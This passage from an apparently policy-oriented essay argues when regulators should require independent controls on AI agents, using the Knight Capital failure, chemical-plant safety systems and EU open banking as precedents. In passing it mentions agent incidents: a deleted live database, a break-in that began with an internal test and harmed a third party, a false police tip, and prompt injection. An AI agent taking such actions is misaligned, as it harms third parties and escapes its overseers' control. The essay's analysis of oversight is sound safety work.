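Such a trial would have to be large. If one task in a thousand causes harm without the rules, researchers would need about 47,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rules halve the rate. A big bank's agents might handle that many fairly quickly. But few banks would leave a third of their payments without permission rules for an experiment, so the first trials would probably use lower-stakes work or compare strict rules with looser ones.

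## When regulators require independent controls

In other fields, regulators have required independent controls without waiting for a trial like that. US stockbrokers must check their customers' orders before an exchange receives them. Chemical plants keep their emergency shutdown systems separate from their everyday controls, and European banks check a payment firm's certificate before giving it access to a customer's account. These cases help answer the second question that divides the views on agents, which is when regulators stop trusting a party to control itself.

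### Brokers and "naked" access

A hedge fund that isn't a member of a stock exchange has to trade through a broker that is. By 2010 many brokers let fast-trading customers send orders directly to exchanges under the broker's identification code. Some of these orders bypassed the broker's systems, and with "naked" access nobody checked them before they reached the exchange. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the 2010 document in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its market access rule, cites an estimate that naked access accounted for 38% of US stock trading.

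Customers liked the arrangement because it was fast and cheap and kept their strategies private. The broker was legally responsible for every order sent under its code, including orders it knew nothing about. Some brokers relied on a customer's assurance that the customer had its own controls.

A trading program could send more than 1,000 orders a second. The SEC calculated what would happen if a faulty one ran for two minutes before anybody noticed, with an average order of 300 shares at $20 each:

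1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

Smaller accidents had already happened. In September 2008 a burst of mistaken orders from one firm briefly cut Google's share price by as much as 93%. A year later Southwest Securities reported a $6.3 million quarterly loss after a broker that traded through it went far over its credit limits. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010. That May, before the rule was final, the whole market fell more than 5% within minutes and then recovered.

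### What the market access rule requires

Under Rule 15c3-5, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker needs controls that are "reasonably designed" to stop an order before it reaches the exchange if:

- it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit
- its price or size is outside a set range, or it looks like a duplicate
- the customer or broker isn't allowed to trade that security
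- it breaks another rule that applies before an order goes in, such as a halt in trading

The broker sets its own limits, so a firm that serves small investors can choose different ones from a firm that serves high-speed traders. The broker must count orders when they are submitted, before they lead to trades, although it may discount orders that are unlikely to be executed.

The SEC also explained how to apply one credit limit in several places. A broker that gives a customer $1 million of credit across five exchanges can set a limit of $200,000 at each, as long as it never moves unused credit from one exchange to another. Northmill could use the same method to stop its two banks from together paying out twice its €20,000 daily limit. If it gave each bank a limit of €10,000, neither would need to know what the other had paid. But some payments would wait for approval at one bank while the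 other bank's allowance went unused.

The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The SEC thought a customer who ran them would in effect be policing itself. A broker may buy the software from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer, and only the broker's own staff may adjust the limits. The one exception is that a customer that is itself a registered broker, and knows the final customer better, can take over some regulatory checks under a written contract. It can't take over the credit limits, and the first broker remains responsible for all the controls.

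Several firms told the SEC that exchanges should check the orders, since an exchange could treat all its orders alike. The SEC let exchanges add their own checks but kept the main duty on brokers, who take on the immediate financial risk of each order. An exchange also receives only the orders sent to it, so it couldn't enforce a single credit limit across several exchanges by itself.

Brokers earn money from their customers' trading, so they aren't financially independent. But they have more reason to be strict than a certifier that loses little when it approves a bad agent, because they may have to cover a customer's unpaid losses. This reasoning doesn't apply when the bad orders come from the broker's own trading or systems, which the rule also covers, because the broker is then policing itself.

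### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, eight months after the last parts of the rule took effect, it lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

Knight's router was a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that had once turned it on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that the old function used to check whether an order was complete, without retesting the function. When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for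 shares that customers had already received.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

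Knight's staff had chances to intervene. A system sent them 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. When the market opened, senior staff noticed the huge positions on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits and couldn't block orders. Then, while trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and they started making the same error.

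The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit could have stopped the router almost at once.

The rule already required a control of this kind. Knight's review of its own compliance mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. Its chief executive had to certify each year that the controls complied with the rule, but the 2012 certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying, and nobody at the firm noticed the difference. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote real prices. It fixed that fault but didn't check whether its other systems could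 send bad orders.

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), this was the first penalty under the rule. The payment was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. The Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reported that Knight's shares had fallen by three-quarters in two days.

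Knight bore an enormous loss itself, but the prospect of such a loss hadn't led it to connect a $2 million limit to its router. This casts doubt on the view that liability is enough to make companies careful. An outside assessor might have asked the question that Knight's review missed, although DigiNotar's auditors missed problems too.

The case can't show how many accidents the rule has prevented, because blocked orders rarely make the news. The rule did end naked access, the practice it targeted. *Market Access*, a guide from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, describes the practice as effectively prohibited.

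### Separate safety systems in chemical plants

A chemical plant's everyday control system keeps temperatures and pressures near their targets. A second system, the safety system, stays idle unless a reading becomes dangerous, and then it shuts the process down. IEC 61511 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety systems in the process industry. Its 2003 edition requires owners either to build the control system to the safety standard as well or to keep it separate and independent enough that it can't compromise the safety system (IEC, 2003).

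An owner who chooses separation can't claim that the control system reduces the risk by a factor of ten or more. After a shutdown, the safety system normally has to keep the plant in a safe state until somebody resets it. Operators normally need an emergency button that works without the safety system's computer.

A simple calculation shows why separation matters. Suppose a fault in the control system would overpressurise a reactor once every ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in 100. If the two fail independently, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years:

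0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year

Now suppose both systems use the same pressure gauge, and a stuck gauge causes a tenth of the control faults. The safety system does nothing in those cases, because its reading looks normal too:

0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0109 a year

The accident now happens about once in 92 years. A payment server has the same weakness if it checks an agent's payments against a supplier register that the agent can edit.

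Separation also makes the safety system easier to test. Engineers change the everyday controls far more often than the safety system. Keeping the two apart lets them do so without affecting the safety system, according to *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from The 61508 Association, an industry group. Similarly, a company could replace its agent's model every few months without changing its payment rules.

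Separation is a matter of degree. In older plants, the two systems often came from different suppliers and were not connected. Newer designs may share a network or an engineer's workstation, and a few run both systems on one controller. The 61508 Association accepts all these designs but warns that the more the systems share, the more owners have to do to demonstrate independence and the higher the risk of cyberattack.

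Safety engineers can also write down exactly what the system must do. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university text by Lundteigen, gives the example of a gas detector that must raise its first alarm at no more than 20% of the lowest gas concentration that can explode. In another example, the software must respond to high reactor pressure within half a second, which leaves no time to wait for a person.

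### A scale of independence

Somebody also has to judge whether the safety system is good enough. IEC 61508, the broader standard behind IEC 61511, grades safety functions from 1 to 4 by how reliable they need to be, and the assessor has to be more independent at the higher grades. The table combines the standard's reliability ranges for functions that act only in an emergency with its scale of assessors, as given in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*:

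| Grade | Permitted chance of failing when needed | Who may assess it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | An independent person |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | An independent person, but preferably a separate department |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A separate department, but preferably an independent organisation |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An independent organisation only |

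IEC 61511 requires a functional safety assessment before a plant starts up with dangerous materials inside. According to The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), the owner is responsible for arranging it, and the assessors recommend accepting the system, accepting it with conditions or rejecting it. Two simpler standards for factory machines don't explicitly require one.

*Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), which gives guidance for American mines, explains that an independent person can be a colleague who had no direct responsibility for the work. An "independent organisation" can belong to the same company if it has separate management and resources, according to an extract from the IEC's advice in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*. A large chemical company may therefore be able to meet the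 top grade of independence without hiring outsiders.

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats IEC 61511 as relevant good practice when it judges whether a company has obeyed the law, according to HSE's *Discipline guidance*. This gives the standard much of the force of a legal requirement, though it isn't a law, and lets engineers revise the details without new legislation.

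A similar scale could work for agents. A colleague might check an agent that sorts support tickets, a separate department might check one that pays suppliers, and an outside organisation might check one that can move bank customers' money.

### Open banking in Europe

European banks once had a problem with payment firms that banks now have with AI agents. Firms such as Germany's Sofort asked customers for their banking passwords and logged in on their behalf. Banks objected on security grounds, but many of these firms also competed with the banks' own services. The EU responded with its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which took effect in January 2018 and gave customers the right to use such firms even if the firm had no contract with the bank. In return, it required the firms to be licensed or registered and to identify themselves.

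A national authority first examines the firm's management, security and finances, including its insurance. A qualified trust service provider, which is a certificate authority under government supervision, then issues the firm's certificate. Under Article 34 of the EU's technical standards for PSD2, the certificate contains the firm's authorisation number, the authority that supervises it and the services it may provide.

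Suppose a customer uses a payment firm to pay a shop €40 from a bank account. The bank's server would typically take these steps:

1. Confirm that the firm holds the private key that belongs to the certificate.
2. Check the signature on the certificate, and that its issuer is on the EU's list of qualified providers.
3. Check that the certificate hasn't expired and that the provider hasn't revoked it.
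4. Compare the request with the firm's permitted services, since a firm that may only read accounts can't start a payment.
5. Ask the customer to confirm the payment, usually with a phone as well as a password or fingerprint.

The confirmation in step 5 is tied to the amount and the payee. If the firm changes €40 to €400, the customer's approval no longer works. Banks can skip this step for some payments, including many of €30 or less.

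A customer can withdraw consent for the firm's future access at any time, but generally can't recall a payment after authorising the firm to start it. The bank can block the firm immediately if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access, but not simply because the firm is a competitor. If the bank does block the firm, it must report the incident to the authority.

The certificate provider must publish a revocation within 24 hours of receiving a valid request. The authority can withdraw the firm's licence, but it needs legal grounds and may take much longer. If nobody tells the provider that the authority has withdrawn the licence, the certificate may stay valid, so a careful bank also checks the authority's public register. Visa can remove an agent's operator from its registry faster, but PSD2 gives the payment firm more protection from a gatekeeper with its own commercial interests.

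The certificate, like an agent's token, can't reveal a prompt injection, so the customer's confirmation and the bank's own fraud checks would have to catch a bad payment.

### What the cases have in common

Seven conditions might explain why regulators required independence in these cases:

| Condition | Market access | Chemical plants | Open banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to third parties | Other investors | Workers and neighbours | Customers and their banks |
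| Action too fast for people | Yes | Often | Usually not; customers confirm most payments |
| Conflict of interest | Customers want speed and fewer checks | A shutdown stops production | The firm wants access, and the bank may want to exclude a rival |
| A point every action must pass | The broker's check before the exchange | The valve or switch that shuts the process down | The bank's server |
| Limits that can be written down | Credit, price and size | Pressure, temperature and gas levels | Permitted services, amount and payee |
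| Available assessors | Not needed in advance; brokers review themselves | Yes | Yes, authorities and certificate providers |
| A prompting incident | Several trading errors | Major accidents | No single accident; the dispute was largely about competition |

In 1976, a chemical plant in Seveso, Italy, released a toxic cloud. It is the best-known of the accidents that changed industrial safety law in Europe, and the EU's rules on major industrial accidents are still named after the town.

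All three cases involve harm to third parties, a conflict of interest, a point every action must pass through, and limits that can be written down. Each of the other three conditions is missing from at least one case, so they seem less essential. An incident can help a proposal become law, and speed affects whether a person can make the final decision. The shortage of assessors didn't stop the SEC, because it gave the job to brokers that already handled the orders.

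Under these rules, brokers approve individual orders, plant safety systems trigger shutdowns and banks approve payments. The government sets duties, issues licences or punishes failures rather than approving each action. A central authority that decides every agent's permissions therefore looks unlikely, even where the case for independence is strong.

The pattern is an inference from three cases in which regulators acted, so it can't show how often they did nothing under the same conditions. The EU AI Act offers a partial comparison because it mostly lets providers of hiring systems assess themselves. A hiring system can harm applicants, and its provider wants to sell it, but a limit that separates fair decisions from unfair ones is harder to write down than a limit on safe pressure. Self-assessment therefore fits the pattern, although the cost of outside assessments could also explain why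 the Act allows it.

### Applying the conditions to agents

The same conditions hold to very different degrees for agents that make payments, agents that work on a company's own software and agents that act on the open web:

| Condition | Payments | Company software | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to third parties | Yes: account holders, shops and banks | Sometimes; the company often bears most of it | Yes: site owners and their users |
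| Action too fast for people | Yes, unless a person confirms each payment | Often | Often |
| Conflict of interest | Yes, if the operator earns from purchases but doesn't cover losses | Weaker, but the company may put speed first | Yes, if the operator wants a task finished and a site bears the cost |
| A point every action must pass | Yes, the bank or card network | Possible, if the company closes the other routes | No, each site has its own |
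| Limits that can be written down | Mostly | Some | Few |
| Available assessors | Bank supervisors exist, but few can test agents | Internal security teams; outside specialists are scarce | Few |
| A prompting incident | Banks reacted to break-ins elsewhere | Yes, including a deleted live database | Yes, including the false police tip |

#### Payments

Payments are the closest match to the earlier cases. If regulators do act, they could follow the market access rule and put the limits on an agent's payments under the direct and exclusive control of the bank that holds the account. The agent's operator couldn't then raise the €5,000 limit, even if the operator's software had originally set it. The customer could still choose a lower limit.

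Regulators could also adopt PSD2's restriction on banks, which would require JPMorgan to admit agents from licensed operators unless it had evidence of fraud or another security reason to refuse. This would answer part of the objection to gatekeepers, though someone would still have to decide which operators to license.

Such a rule wouldn't stop every bad payment. A confirmation showing €2,400 would probably alert the customer who wanted a sofa for under €900, but it wouldn't help if the agent chose the wrong €850 sofa.

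#### Company software

An agent that works on its own company's databases resembles the equipment in a chemical plant. The company owns both the agent and the data, so regulators have less reason to put an outsider in charge. They could instead require a separate system to hold the credentials and enforce the limits, plus a more independent assessor where mistakes could do more damage. The Knight case suggests that a company may not adopt these controls just because it would bear the loss.

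Some limits, such as a ban on deleting live records, are easy to write, but the case of the lost iCloud documents showed that others are not.

The argument for independence is much stronger when an internal agent can reach outside systems. The Hugging Face break-in began with an internal test but harmed a third party, and OpenAI had an interest in continuing its tests. The connection between the test systems and the internet was a natural place for a control. A rule could take authority over that connection away from the team running the test and require an outside assessor for the most capable models. This would resemble the chemical industry's scale more than a public registry of permissions.

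#### The open web

Agents on the open web can harm outsiders, but a mandatory control would be hard to build. An agent can contact millions of sites, and no single intermediary, like a bank or broker, handles all of that traffic. Some large hosting companies handle traffic for many sites, but putting them in charge of the control would create the kind of gatekeeper that supporters of an open web oppose. The developer of a hosted model processes every request to that model, but it can't serve as an independent check on its own model, and an operator can avoid it by running an open model.

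The limits are also hard to write. A police website can limit how many tips a sender submits, but it can't detect false tips from the form. Regulators are therefore more likely to require operators to identify their agents, keep records and report incidents than to have an independent body approve each action.

### Evidence that would change the answer

More cases could weaken this pattern by showing that regulators have often required independent checks on individual actions where nobody could write down clear limits. Clear limits would then matter less than they seem to here. The law can require an outside assessor even for work that depends heavily on judgement, as it does for financial audits, so clear limits may matter mainly for controls that have to accept or refuse each action.

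It would also help to find activities that met all four shared conditions but that regulators left to self-control. A few such cases might only show that regulators were slow, but many would suggest that politics, cost or industry influence matters more than the conditions do.

For agents, the most useful evidence would come from the trial described earlier. If harm were as rare under operators' controls as under outsiders' controls, the argument for mandatory independence would be much weaker, even for payments. The argument would be stronger if investigators repeatedly found that operators had raised their own limits before a loss, or had left those limits disconnected as Knight did. Large losses from payments within a bank's limits would point to a different problem, because a more independent bank would have approved them too.
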